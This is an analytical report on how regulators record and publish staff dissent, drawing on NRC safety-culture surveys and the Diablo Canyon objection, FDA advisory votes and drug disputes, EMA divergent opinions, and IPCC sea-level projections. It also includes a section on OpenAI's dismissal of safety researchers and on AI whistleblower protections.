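Surveys of objectors leave out everyone who was too afraid to object, so the inspector general's surveys of all staff are more useful here. In 2015, when 70% of employees responded, about 62% said they would be willing to use the two procedures and about 15% said no. Of the unwilling, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. So about 12% of respondents would avoid the procedures at least partly out of fear. The inspector general didn't ask the undecided why they hesitated.

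The same surveys show that staff can become less afraid to speak up. The share of NRC staff who thought it was safe to do so rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, although it had barely changed since 2009.

Lochbaum's 2015 post reported that 15% of staff surveyed in 2009 and 2012 would *not* use the opinion programme. His *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) reversed the figure, stating that only 15% were willing to raise a concern through the programme. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, repeats the error in its web summary of the same title (2017), and many readers will have seen this much more alarming number.

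Some of his other figures hold up better:

| Lochbaum's claim in 2017 | What the NRC's survey results show |
|---|---|
| 15% were willing to file an opinion (2009 and 2012) | About 15% were unwilling |
| 39% did not believe they could tell the truth without fear of reprisal (2012) | 61% believed staff could, and the other 39% includes the undecided |
| 13% could not disclose a suspected violation of law without fear (2015) | 75% said they could and 12% were neutral, which leaves 13% |

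He also says that in 2013, 53% of the workforce thought their colleagues would not use non-concurrence. The inspector general surveyed all staff in 2012 and 2015 but not in 2013. The figure may come from the enforcement office's 2013 survey about non-concurrence, in which case "the workforce" could be too broad.

The NRC study may contain a similar error. It reports that about a third of staff in 2015 thought the procedures damaged careers, whereas Lochbaum gives 18% for 2012. The survey asked whether the procedures had *no* negative effect, so a writer could easily mistake one answer for the other.

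The corrected numbers still support Lochbaum's main complaint, that the NRC tolerates more fear in its own offices than at the plants it regulates. In 2003, for instance, 7% of workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio said they could not raise concerns without fear of retaliation, and the NRC was pressing the plant's owner to improve. The questions differed, so the comparison with the NRC's 13% is rough.

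None of these surveys compares staff who expect publication with staff who don't. According to the notes on other organisations in Harrison's review, the US drug regulator got better staff survey results after it made differing opinions more visible. But the notes give no figures, and "visible" might mean visible only to colleagues. A better test would be to count how many NRC objectors choose to make their objections public, and to ask those who choose privacy why.

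### Michael Peck and Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the California coast. In 2008 scientists discovered the Shoreline Fault nearby. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, sent the NRC a new study of the local geology in 2011. According to Peck's *Differing Professional Opinion*, the study found that three local faults could shake the ground much harder than the earthquake used to set the plant's design limits.

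Peck concluded that the reactors were running outside the terms of their licence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* says he thought the company hadn't fully checked whether shaking from the Shoreline Fault could damage vital equipment, and had used unacceptable methods in other evaluations. He did not say that disaster was near. The summary in the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains* reports no immediate safety problem, but says that running a plant outside its design limits erodes the safety margin.

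Peck began with a non-concurrence in 2012 and filed his opinion in July 2013. He asked the NRC to publish it, according to Friends of the Earth's *Diablo Canyon secret document details federal safety alarm* (2014). The agency still hadn't done so in August 2014, when the Associated Press reported the opinion's contents. Peck told the local paper New Times that he was not allowed to comment on documents about a pending decision. Under its original policy, the NRC had promised to publish an opinion along with its response, so it had a reason to wait. But an agency with such a rule can keep a dissent private by taking a long time to answer it.

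The NRC rejected the opinion in September 2014, about fourteen months after Peck filed it. Mark Satorius, the agency's top staff official, said Peck had wrongly excluded an earlier evaluation of the larger Hosgri fault, which Satorius considered part of the plant's licence. The agency concluded that the plant could withstand any earthquake on the Shoreline Fault. It conceded in its report that there was "more than one appropriate evaluation method", the Santa Barbara Independent reported. The two sides therefore disagreed more about which earthquake analysis the licence required than about how hard the ground might shake.

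Peck's view of the process seems to have soured. Peck (2014), in *How the NRC got it wrong on Diablo Canyon*, wrote that the NRC had "carefully considered" his recommendations. Four months later, Peck (2015), in *Letter from Dr. Michael Peck to Senator Barbara Boxer*, complained that the agency had been more interested in justifying its past decisions than in addressing his points. He also argued that if the company had applied to amend its licence, as he thought it should, the public would have been notified and could have asked for a hearing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014* alleges that the agency responded to a Diablo Canyon inspector's objections with harassment and investigations that found no wrongdoing. The Union is a campaign group, so its account needs support from a more neutral source.

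The reactors kept running, and in March 2024 three campaign groups asked the NRC to order the plant's immediate closure, according to the agency's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (2025). Peck did not win the argument through publicity, though the absence of a large earthquake since then doesn't prove him wrong. His case shows that some dissenters want their opinions published. If the NRC had published his when he filed it, outsiders could have questioned the Hosgri argument before the agency made its decision.

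### The 2026 reform

In March 2026 the NRC set itself much shorter deadlines for answering staff dissent. It now aims to answer a non-concurrence in 11–15 business days, instead of the 59 it used to take, and a differing professional opinion in 11–21, instead of the old target of 135. Staff use these procedures about ten times a year or less, out of thousands of decisions. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) quotes Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, who said the cases had been slow to resolve and many were "not all that safety significant". The 2024 ADVANCE Act had required the agency to keep any delay in proportion to the safety importance of the objection, and an executive order on NRC reform also called for efficiency.

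Under the new system, staff first use a screening tool to rank an objection's importance to safety and check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue. The people assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish it. The NRC tried this on two non-concurrences and took an average of 7.5 business days.

Former NRC officials had asked for something similar. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) describes discussions with former commissioners, managers and staff. The participants valued formal dissent, and one "shudder[ed] to think" what would happen without it. But they said that cases sometimes dragged on for years, and that some objectors only wanted to put their view on record. Lutz and Cole have a reason to favor speed, since they work for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants faster licensing of new reactors.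 Objectors also have a reason to want quicker answers. The auditors in 2000 found one opinion that had been open for at least six years, and if the agency publishes an opinion only with its answer, a quicker answer means earlier publication.

It is less clear whether the new deadlines leave enough time to find out who is right. King says the reviews will be just as thorough, but neither of the two trials included a differing professional opinion, which is an objection to a position the agency has already taken. In 2000, panels at headquarters met their 30-day deadline for reporting on an objection 11% of the time.

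Peck's objection shows the difficulty with screening. According to his letter, the NRC justified its inaction by saying his concerns had no immediate safety significance. The new tool might therefore have ranked them low, and reviewers would have had a few weeks to decide which earthquake analysis the licence required. An objector may also be disputing the judgement that the problem is minor, in which case the agency has to take a side before it can decide how carefully to examine the dispute.

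### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI says it dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026 for mishandling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Part of the dispute concerns METR. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job.

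This case is a poor test of whether publishing dissent gets people fired, because the dispute is about what an employee may tell an outside assessor. If OpenAI is right, three people mishandled confidential information, and colleagues who object through approved channels have little reason to worry. But staff at an AI company can lose their jobs for the kind of contact that external review depends on if the researchers' account is correct. An outsider would need to see the messages and the policy to judge.

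The researchers' request for written rules on working with outside assessors makes sense whichever account is right. An NRC employee can read the procedure and tick a box on a form before objecting.

OpenAI could find out how many of its safety staff are afraid to disagree by asking them, as the NRC did, whether they would file a formal objection and, if not, why. It would need an outside body to run the survey and keep the answers confidential, because members of a small safety team would be easy to identify, as the NRC's few objectors are.

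Written protection helps only if somebody enforces it. The NRC already banned retaliation in 2000, but its reprisal study found in 2018 that the agency still had no specific procedure for investigating retaliation complaints from people who had raised safety concerns. A later directive (NRC, 2023) refers to such a procedure. It also says that using the opinion programme does not affect an employee's right to take safety concerns to the inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel (which protects federal whistleblowers) or Congress.

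California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier model developers who are responsible for managing serious safety risks. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can act on it. Outside evaluators such as METR are not among the listed recipients. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would discourage them from raising safety concerns in public.

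SB 53 and Anthropic's reporting channel are mainly for employees who believe something dangerous is happening or the company has broken a rule. Peck's objection might have qualified, since he thought the plant was violating its licence. An AI assessor who thinks a colleague has read too much into a test result may have no violation or catastrophic risk to report. The NRC's procedures cover ordinary technical disagreements like this, but SB 53 does not.

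## Drug approval when reviewers disagree on the record

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug, it has to release its reviewers' reports, including those that don't support the decision, whereas Michael Peck had to ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to publish his objection. The FDA also puts some of its harder decisions to outside experts, who debate and vote in public before the agency decides. Researchers can therefore count how often the assessors disagreed and see what the agency did next.

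### Open votes and released reviews

An FDA advisory committee usually meets for a day. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes the routine. FDA staff and the company each present their analysis of the data, and members of the public can speak. The committee then discusses two to six questions set by the agency and votes on some of them, though the votes don't bind the agency. Anyone can see how each member voted and later read a transcript of 300 to 500 pages.

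Until 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud, one after another. The FDA worried that the first few votes would sway the rest, especially in front of a passionate audience, and critics suspected that members were following one another in ways that favored drug companies. Of 38 votes that Urfalino and Costa collected, 17 were unanimous. Members now vote at the same time, then read their votes into the record and explain them if they wish. A secret ballot would also have stopped members from copying each other, but nobody seems to have seriously proposed one. People inside and outside the agency wanted to know how each expert had voted, probably because so many experts had worked for drug companies.

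Within about a month of approving a new drug, the FDA must release a file that includes the reports of its own medical, statistical and pharmacology reviewers and any memos by their managers. If the statistician thought the trials had failed, the public can read that objection and see how the manager answered it.

### How often reviewers disagree

In *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents*, MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020) searched the files on 174 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015 and found disagreement in 42. Most of the disagreement concerned the terms of approval, such as safety warnings, follow-up studies or the wording of the label. In 12 files, reviewers or managers disagreed about whether to approve the drug.

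Eleven of those 12 drugs came with a required follow-up study or a programme to manage their risks. MacGregor and colleagues don't say how many of the other 162 drugs had similar conditions, so these may have been routine rather than a concession to the dissenters.

The sample also leaves out disputes that sceptical reviewers won, because the FDA releases these files only for drugs it approves. The opponents of approval therefore lost all 12 disputes. This omission also affects which staff appear to dissent. Medical reviewers opposed approval in five of the six such disputes they had with other disciplines or managers, while office directors opposed it in none of their five. But an office director who opposed a drug could usually stop it, which would have kept the dispute out of the sample.

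Two studies compare advisory committee votes with what the FDA did next. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), published in the Milbank Quarterly, covers 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's advice 22% of the time, and did so more often when the committee was divided. In three quarters of those cases, the agency was more restrictive than the committee. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and seems to show the opposite, that most departures were approvals after a negative vote.

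The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. The Milbank study followed each decision for one year, while Daval and colleagues also checked what had happened by late 2022:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

(The totals in the last column are smaller because Daval and colleagues dropped eight votes that a later vote had replaced.)

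After one year, the FDA had gone against 30 votes, and in 22 of these cases (73%, almost exactly the Milbank figure) it had held back a drug the committee supported. By November 2022, 25 decisions still went against the committee's vote, and only five of them held back a drug it supported. Much of the apparent caution after one year was therefore delay. Some of the late approvals may have been reasonable, since companies had time to produce new evidence, but the FDA rarely asked the committee to review it.

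The Milbank study found that the FDA was slower than its advisers both to approve new products and to take safety action on products already on sale. An agency that cared only about avoiding harm would have been quicker to take safety action, so "caution" may also be the wrong word for the FDA's habit.

None of these studies shows whether the dissenters were right. MacGregor and colleagues did not check whether the disputed drugs later needed new safety warnings, and the other two studies compare votes with decisions, not with patient outcomes.

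### Rosiglitazone

Rosiglitazone was a widely used diabetes pill that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. In May 2007 the outside researchers Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and found that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, with a confidence interval from 3% to 98%. That July an advisory committee voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased heart risk, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs. The FDA added a prominent warning and left rosiglitazone on the market.

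The head of the FDA office that monitors drugs after approval had wanted the drug withdrawn. In October 2009 the same official wrote to superiors that its benefits "do not outweigh its risks", in a memo that Science-Based Medicine quotes. By April 2010, according to BioCentury's *FDA's safety project* (2010), two senators had accused FDA managers of causing thousands of preventable heart attacks by ignoring staff who wanted to withdraw the drug.

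In July 2010, the FDA asked 33 outside advisers what to do about Avandia. Twelve voted to withdraw the drug, ten to restrict it, seven to add warnings and three to change nothing, while one abstained, according to Cardiovascular Business' *NEJM: The Avandia chronicles, what to take from it*. Associated Press' *FDA Panels Votes to Keep Avandia* (2010) reported this as a 20–12 vote to keep the drug on sale. That was correct, but a reporter could also have written that the panel voted 22–10 for at least restricting it, or 29–3 for further action. A published vote count doesn't protect readers from a misleading summary if the vote had more than two options.

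In September the FDA restricted Avandia, which was also the middle voter's choice if the options are ranked from harshest to mildest. European regulators suspended it. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, had received opposing recommendations from two of her offices and "split the difference", in the words of Pink Sheet's *Anatomy Of The Avandia Decision*. In a published 12-page memo, quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve*, she wrote that the evidence of heart risk was "not robust or consistent", but that there were several signs of danger and nothing reliable to refute them.

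Three years later, the FDA lifted most of the restrictions. Experts had re-examined the heart attacks and deaths in a large trial called RECORD, and the agency concluded that the results did not confirm the 2007 warning. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) notes that an advisory committee had recommended modifying the restrictions that June.

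People who distrust published dissent can fairly point to this case. The staff who wanted the drug withdrawn had the support of a public campaign, and the agency later decided that the evidence didn't support even the milder restrictions. But RECORD did not prove them wrong. According to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*, the trial estimated a 14% increase in heart attacks, with an interval from a 20% reduction to a 63% increase. That range includes the 43% increase Nissen and Wolski had reported. The 2013 committee found the trial reliable but remained unsure about the drug's effect on the heart, as Pink Sheet's *Avandia Committee Gives Split Vote To Drug, But FDA Clear Winner* reports.

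The warning was also hard to take back. Doctors had begun avoiding the drug years earlier, without waiting for the FDA. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* cites studies showing that prescriptions fell dramatically in the United States and Europe after the 2007 paper. By the time the FDA lifted its restrictions, most people thought lifting them made no practical difference, according to AJMC, a journal on managed care. If the drug was safe, some patients permanently lost a useful treatment. Keeping the FDA's internal dispute private would not have prevented this, however, because doctors were reacting to a paper that outsiders had published in a medical journal.

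### Eteplirsen

Eteplirsen treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them before age 40. Patients have almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells. The drug's maker, Sarepta, hoped it would help about 13% of patients produce a shortened version of the protein.

For serious diseases, the FDA can grant accelerated approval if a drug changes a laboratory measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company then has to confirm the benefit in further trials. Neither the law nor the FDA defines "reasonably likely", and the dispute over eteplirsen was largely about what those words should mean.

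In April 2016 an advisory committee voted 7–6 against accelerated approval of eteplirsen. A consumer representative and two patient representatives cast three of the six votes in favour. Woodcock had been leaning towards approval since 2014, and on 4 May she told her staff that she intended to grant it, before she had seen drafts of their final reports. Most of what the public knows about the next four months comes from *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016), a memo by the FDA's acting chief scientist that the agency released after the approval.

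Ellis Unger, who ran the office responsible for the drug, and other senior staff urged Woodcock to wait for better data. The FDA asked Sarepta to analyse muscle samples from a trial that was still running, and sent staff to the laboratory to watch. Dystrophin had risen in the 12 boys with usable results, but on average by only about 0.3% of the normal level. In one boy it rose by more than 1% of the normal level.

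Woodcock and Unger agreed that this result was reliable and that dystrophin was the right thing to measure. BioPharma Dive reports that Unger thought a patient would need about 10% of the normal level to benefit. Woodcock thought even a small increase might help. She had told the advisory committee that regulators work hard to avoid approving a useless drug but give little thought to the opposite mistake of rejecting one that works, which harms patients. They therefore disagreed partly about how much doubt to accept when boys are dying and have no other specific treatment, and more expertise in muscle biology would not have settled the disagreement.

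Unger appealed in July. A review board under Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, interviewed him, Woodcock and a member of the review team who asked to remain anonymous. The board found that Unger had had a fair chance to make his case, but it feared that Woodcock's early involvement "could have chilled scientific debate". The anonymous reviewer knew the research on dystrophin well and could have challenged Woodcock's reading of it, but had kept quiet because Woodcock seemed to have made up her mind. As at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the reviewer stayed silent because of a superior, and the board did not mention fear of publication.

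Borio added that she considered the evidence inadequate, and she also objected to the dose. Animal studies suggested that much higher doses might produce far more dystrophin. The review team had recommended testing at least 200 milligrams per kilogram a week, but the boys in the trials had received 30 or 50. The board urged the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or ask a panel of experts to do so. Califf deferred to Woodcock, calling the decision "a matter of reasoned expert opinion and judgment". According to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, he said he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved.

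The FDA approved eteplirsen in September 2016, required another trial and published the dispute. Unger's objections did not stop the approval, but he and his colleagues had helped get better data from new samples beforehand. Without those data, Woodcock would have had to rely mainly on a 12-patient study that she considered seriously flawed.

Publishing the disagreement let outsiders examine officials' motives as well as the data. Woodcock had told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", because without approval it might not be able to afford to develop similar drugs. This troubled Califf, who questioned her and concluded that she had based her decision on the science. Readers may disagree with him, but they would not have known about the remark if the FDA had published only its decision. Califf also used his memo to call for the correction or retraction of a 2013 paper that had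 exaggerated the drug's effects, according to BioSpace's *Saga Continues for Sarepta as FDA Head Calls for Retraction*.

The case also shows how openness can put pressure on the people who have to decide. Boys with the disease and their parents spoke at a long public hearing, and some members of the public sent the staff abusive letters. The anonymous reviewer thought that by the end of an emotional day the committee had forgotten the legal standard. Testimony at such hearings is usually lopsided. In Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?*, the researcher Leah Rand describes a study of 1,481 testimonies at 161 meetings. Among patients who had taken the drug and their relatives, 99% wanted the FDA to approve it. People whom a drug has failed or harmed seem to attend rarely. The Milbank study found no link between what public speakers said and whether the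 FDA departed from its committee's advice, which is somewhat reassuring, but speakers might still influence the committee itself.

### Aducanumab

The FDA went against a much clearer vote in 2021, when it approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease. Ten of the 11 advisers had said the data did not show that the drug worked well enough, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm*. About a third of the committee resigned after the approval.

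Biogen had stopped both of its large trials of the drug early because they seemed certain to fail. Later analyses of the same data gave inconsistent results. The FDA granted accelerated approval because the drug reduced amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The European Medicines Agency looked at the same evidence and wasn't convinced that less amyloid meant better health. It also worried about abnormalities on patients' brain scans and concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the risks, as *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* recounts.

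The advisers judged whether patients got better, but the agency approved the drug because of a change in patients' brains. An agency can have good reasons to do this, but people who watched the vote will expect to hear them. The Federation cites a survey of more than 400 committee members in which 94% wanted the FDA to develop a way of explaining decisions that go against a committee. It also says that the approval angered the public and made the agency look biased towards approving drugs, but it cites no poll to support these claims, and the experiments on trust did not test them.

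### Fewer meetings and merged reviews

The FDA had begun to disclose less of its internal disagreement before the aducanumab decision. By 2020 it was moving to publish a single integrated review of each drug instead of separate reports. MacGregor and colleagues questioned whether disagreements would still reach the public and whether the change complied with the disclosure law. An integrated review could describe a dispute clearly, perhaps more clearly than separate reports do. But readers have to rely on its writers to mention the dispute, whereas a statistician who signs a separate report can state the objection there.

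Committee meetings also became rarer. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports that the share of newly approved drugs that had first gone to a committee fell from 59% to 6% in about a decade. The FDA could avoid an awkward vote by not calling a meeting, though the decline may partly reflect the cost of meetings, and the agency still followed most of the votes it asked for.

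*As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the number of advisory meetings across the whole agency recovered to 38 in 2024, then dropped to 14 in 2025. The health department had fired most of the staff who knew how to run them. George Tidmarsh, who led the drug centre for part of the year, considered ending committee reviews of individual drugs altogether. But the FDA's new commissioner, Marty Makary, had criticised the agency in 2022 for approving COVID-19 boosters for adolescents without asking its vaccine committee, calling it "a slap in the face to science", according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*.

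In March 2026 the government arranged a press call in which a senior FDA official, speaking anonymously, criticised an experimental treatment for Huntington's disease. Asked why the agency hadn't held a public meeting, the official said that advisory committees were slow and costly, and that their members didn't do their homework. Preparing for a meeting is expensive. Sydnexis told Lawrence that it had spent millions preparing for a meeting on its eye treatment before the FDA cancelled the meeting and then rejected the drug. But at a public meeting the official would have had to give their name and let the company reply.

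The FDA went against its advisory committees more often in 2025. The investment bank Jefferies counted seven committee recommendations that year, and the FDA did not follow three of them (43%), compared with 16% in the previous five years. *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026) lists two approvals after negative votes and one rejection after a positive vote. The sample is very small, and if the old rate still applied, three or more departures out of seven would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

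FDA advisory committee meetings resumed in the spring of 2026 after a nine-month gap, according to BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*. In late July, a committee met to vote on therapies for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*).

Who chooses the members also matters. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new members, which career staff used to do. If political officials choose people who already agree with them, an open vote will show little disagreement even if every member votes honestly. The FDA has also held "expert panels" on subjects of interest to Makary. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), FDA officials say these panels are not subject to the law on federal advisory committees.

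Makary has promised "radical transparency", and the FDA has begun releasing the letters in which it rejects drugs. The older system released reviews only after an approval, so the letters fill part of that gap. Patients can see why the FDA refused a drug and compare its reasons with the company's press release. But a rejection letter gives the agency's position and needn't mention a reviewer who wanted to approve the drug. Outsiders now learn more about the FDA's conclusions but have fewer chances to watch experts argue about them.

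### Divergent opinions in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) debates in private but publishes dissent. Each EU country appoints a member to the committee that assesses medicines. According to *Improving Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Authority*, the members settle national differences over the science before the agency gives its opinion, which the European Commission, the formal decision-maker, mostly "rubberstamps". If the members can't reach a consensus, EU law requires the opinion to include the majority's position and any divergent positions, with the reasons for each. The EMA attaches the divergent positions to its public assessment of the drug.

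European dissenters can therefore change their minds in private and still explain their position publicly if they are outvoted. The EMA publishes a summary of each positive opinion on the Friday after the committee meets, and the fuller assessment later.

Researchers do not seem to have tested whether published dissents affect what doctors prescribe or how regulators monitor a drug. They could start by checking whether drugs with a published dissent later needed more safety warnings than similar drugs without one.

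The EMA has also been more open about drugs that never reach the market. *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures* covers 330 applications that companies withdrew between 2006 and 2024. It classifies 1,040 objections and comments from the agency, a third of which were doubts about whether the drug worked. These were the agency's criticisms of companies, so they don't show how often its own experts disagreed.

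### Whether exposure changed decisions

Daval and colleagues found that a new drug with a favourable committee vote was about nine times as likely to win approval at any given time as one with an unfavourable vote. This can't show that the votes influenced the FDA. Advisers and staff look at the same trials, so they would often agree anyway, and the FDA chooses the committee members and writes the questions they vote on. The advisers might also have given the same advice in private, in which case the publicity would have added nothing.

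The rosiglitazone case is the best evidence that public exposure of disagreement changed an FDA decision. Staff argued unsuccessfully for withdrawal in 2007 and 2009, and the agency restricted the drug only after senators took up their complaint and advisers voted in public. By then, however, new studies also suggested that a rival drug was safer, so the managers might have changed their minds without the pressure. The agency approved eteplirsen and aducanumab even though advisers had voted against them in public.

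The staff reviews come out too late to change the approval they concern, so they are more useful to people who make their own decisions afterwards. A doctor can tell a family that eteplirsen raised dystrophin by about three thousandths of the normal level, and an insurer can read Unger's objections before agreeing to pay for it. A legislator who thinks "reasonably likely" is too vague can see how two senior officials read it differently. The doctors who stopped prescribing rosiglitazone acted before the regulator did, though they were responding to a journal article, not a staff review.

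The prospect of publication may also affect what leaders write before they decide. Woodcock and Califf both had to sign their reasons for overruling the staff, and Borio's board could say that Woodcock's were thin. If the FDA had rejected eteplirsen over the objections of a reviewer who favored approval, the law would not have required the agency to publish that reviewer's report, and the families would have had much less to use in challenging the decision.

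## Climate assessment and the use of dissent against regulation

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a harder job than a drug regulator when its experts disagree, because delegates from member governments must also agree on the wording of its summaries. In 2007 the panel published a range for future sea level that left out the most worrying possibility. By contrast, in 2025 the US government used a report by five critics of mainstream climate science to support repealing its main climate rules.

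### How the IPCC agrees on a text

Volunteer scientists write the IPCC's reports. They send a first draft to other experts and a second to both experts and governments, then revise the text again. Under the IPCC's rules (IPCC, 2013), governments endorse the text in one of three ways. They accept the full chapters as a whole, without debating the wording. They adopt the longer part of a synthesis report section by section. They approve each summary for policymakers, the short document at the front, line by line.

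The IPCC's written rules make generous allowance for dissent. Lead authors must record scientifically valid views that they can't reconcile with the consensus. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who must make sure that an annex describes any significant difference of opinion that remains. Under a separate set of principles (IPCC, 2013), delegates must make every effort to reach consensus and, if they fail, explain the differing views and record them on request.

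Mike Hulme notes in his chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's book on the IPCC that hardly anyone uses the option of a formal minority report on a summary. The foreword to part of the first assessment, in 1990, mentioned "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate" but did not describe them. The IPCC keeps drafts confidential until governments have accepted a report, then publishes them with the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so a determined reader can trace an objection. The initial confidentiality addresses the US National Academy's worry that a first draft would leave the lasting impression.

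Most readers see disagreement only as a confidence rating. Jessica O'Reilly explains the ratings in a chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's *Processes* (2022). Authors first judge the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence for a finding, and how far experts agree. They combine these judgements into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If they can estimate the finding's probability, they use a second scale, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The ratings do disclose disagreement, but in little detail, since "medium agreement" could describe an even split or a few people with one strong objection.

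### The sea-level range of 2007

In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The range covered the expansion of warming water, the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions and the gradual response of the ice sheets. It did not cover the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would start flowing into the sea much faster.

Computer models of the time couldn't simulate how glaciers speed up after an ice shelf breaks up, though scientists had already seen it happen on a small scale. Between 31 January and 5 March 2002, a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica disintegrated, and the glaciers behind it sped up. West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. The IPCC's previous report had estimated how much that ice might add to sea level in later centuries, but the 2007 summary didn't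 mention West Antarctica.

O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer later used interviews and IPCC documents to trace how agreement about West Antarctica fell apart between the two reports. Their abstract appears in a blog post by Curry (2012), *On the rapid disintegration of projections*. (Judith Curry, a climatologist, went on to be one of the five authors of the 2025 report.)

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that consensus was "no longer as critical to governments as a full exploration of uncertainty". Governments already accepted that people were warming the planet and now needed to know how bad it could get. The long extracts in Grist show that the critics were most bothered by the new range, which was narrower than the one in the previous report and had a lower top, although scientists had since seen more reason to worry about the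 ice. The critics presumed that the omission reflected a lack of consensus.

Leaving a disputed contribution out of a projection can bias the result. Suppose ten authors estimate how much fast-moving ice will add to sea level by 2100. Eight say 10 centimetres and two say 100, so the median is 10 and the mean is 28. If they leave the ice out because they can't agree, their projection in effect counts its contribution as zero, which none of them believes. The Lewis panel found a similar fault in the Reactor Safety Study's error range.

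The critics also had a precedent in ozone research. From 1974, scientists projected how much of the ozone layer industrial chemicals would destroy. Nearly all their models omitted a group of chemical reactions that most researchers discounted. Those reactions turned out to explain the ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985. Some scientists had been concerned about the reactions earlier, but assessments had generally played the problem down.

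Solomon, Alley and colleagues replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) that the article made "several misleading statements". They rejected the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk, and pointed to passages in the summary that warned about the ice in words rather than numbers. Their case was reasonable, because nobody had a model they trusted, and an estimate made without one might have looked more reliable than it was.

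Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008), in *Response*, answered that readers notice the numbers in a prominent table and don't read the qualifications. People were already quoting 59 centimetres as the maximum with no caveat. The two sides agreed about what the summary contained but disagreed about whether a written warning makes up for a number that leaves something out. Three of the four critics had helped write the 2007 report, but they made their case in a journal after the report came out.

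Some governments didn't rely on the IPCC's range. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, lists four broad assessments from the next few years, including one by the Dutch Delta Commission, that concluded sea level could rise by more than a metre by 2100. The Netherlands could afford its own study, but a poorer country with a low coast might have had only the IPCC's table.

The IPCC then changed its guidance for the next report, asking authors to describe the range of possible outcomes, including the unlikely extremes, or "tails". That report, in 2013, raised the sea-level projections by about 60%. But the headline figures were still "likely" ranges, which run from the 17th to the 83rd percentile. A city that builds its sea wall for the top of such a range has about a one in six chance of building it too low.

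### Asking the experts one by one

Oppenheimer and colleagues recommended expert elicitation. Two groups later used versions of it to study sea-level rise, and both found that many experts expected a rise above the IPCC's published range.

The first was a simple survey, which one of the researchers describes in a RealClimate post, Stefan (2013), *Sea-level rise*. The researchers wrote to 360 scientists who had recently published on sea level, and 90 replied. On average, these experts put the likely rise by 2100 at 70 to 120 centimetres if emissions kept growing. The top of the IPCC's new range was 98 centimetres, and 65% of the experts gave a higher upper limit. About half thought there was at least a 5% chance of 1.5 metres or more, and 27% thought the same of two metres.

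Most answers to the survey formed one broad cluster around a metre, with a tail of about a dozen people who feared a much larger rise. They didn't split into the two opposing camps that reporters like to present. A regulator that published a chart like this would reveal both a minority view and its size, which a pair of quotations can't do. One weakness of the survey is that three quarters of the experts didn't answer, and the more worried ones may have been keener to reply.

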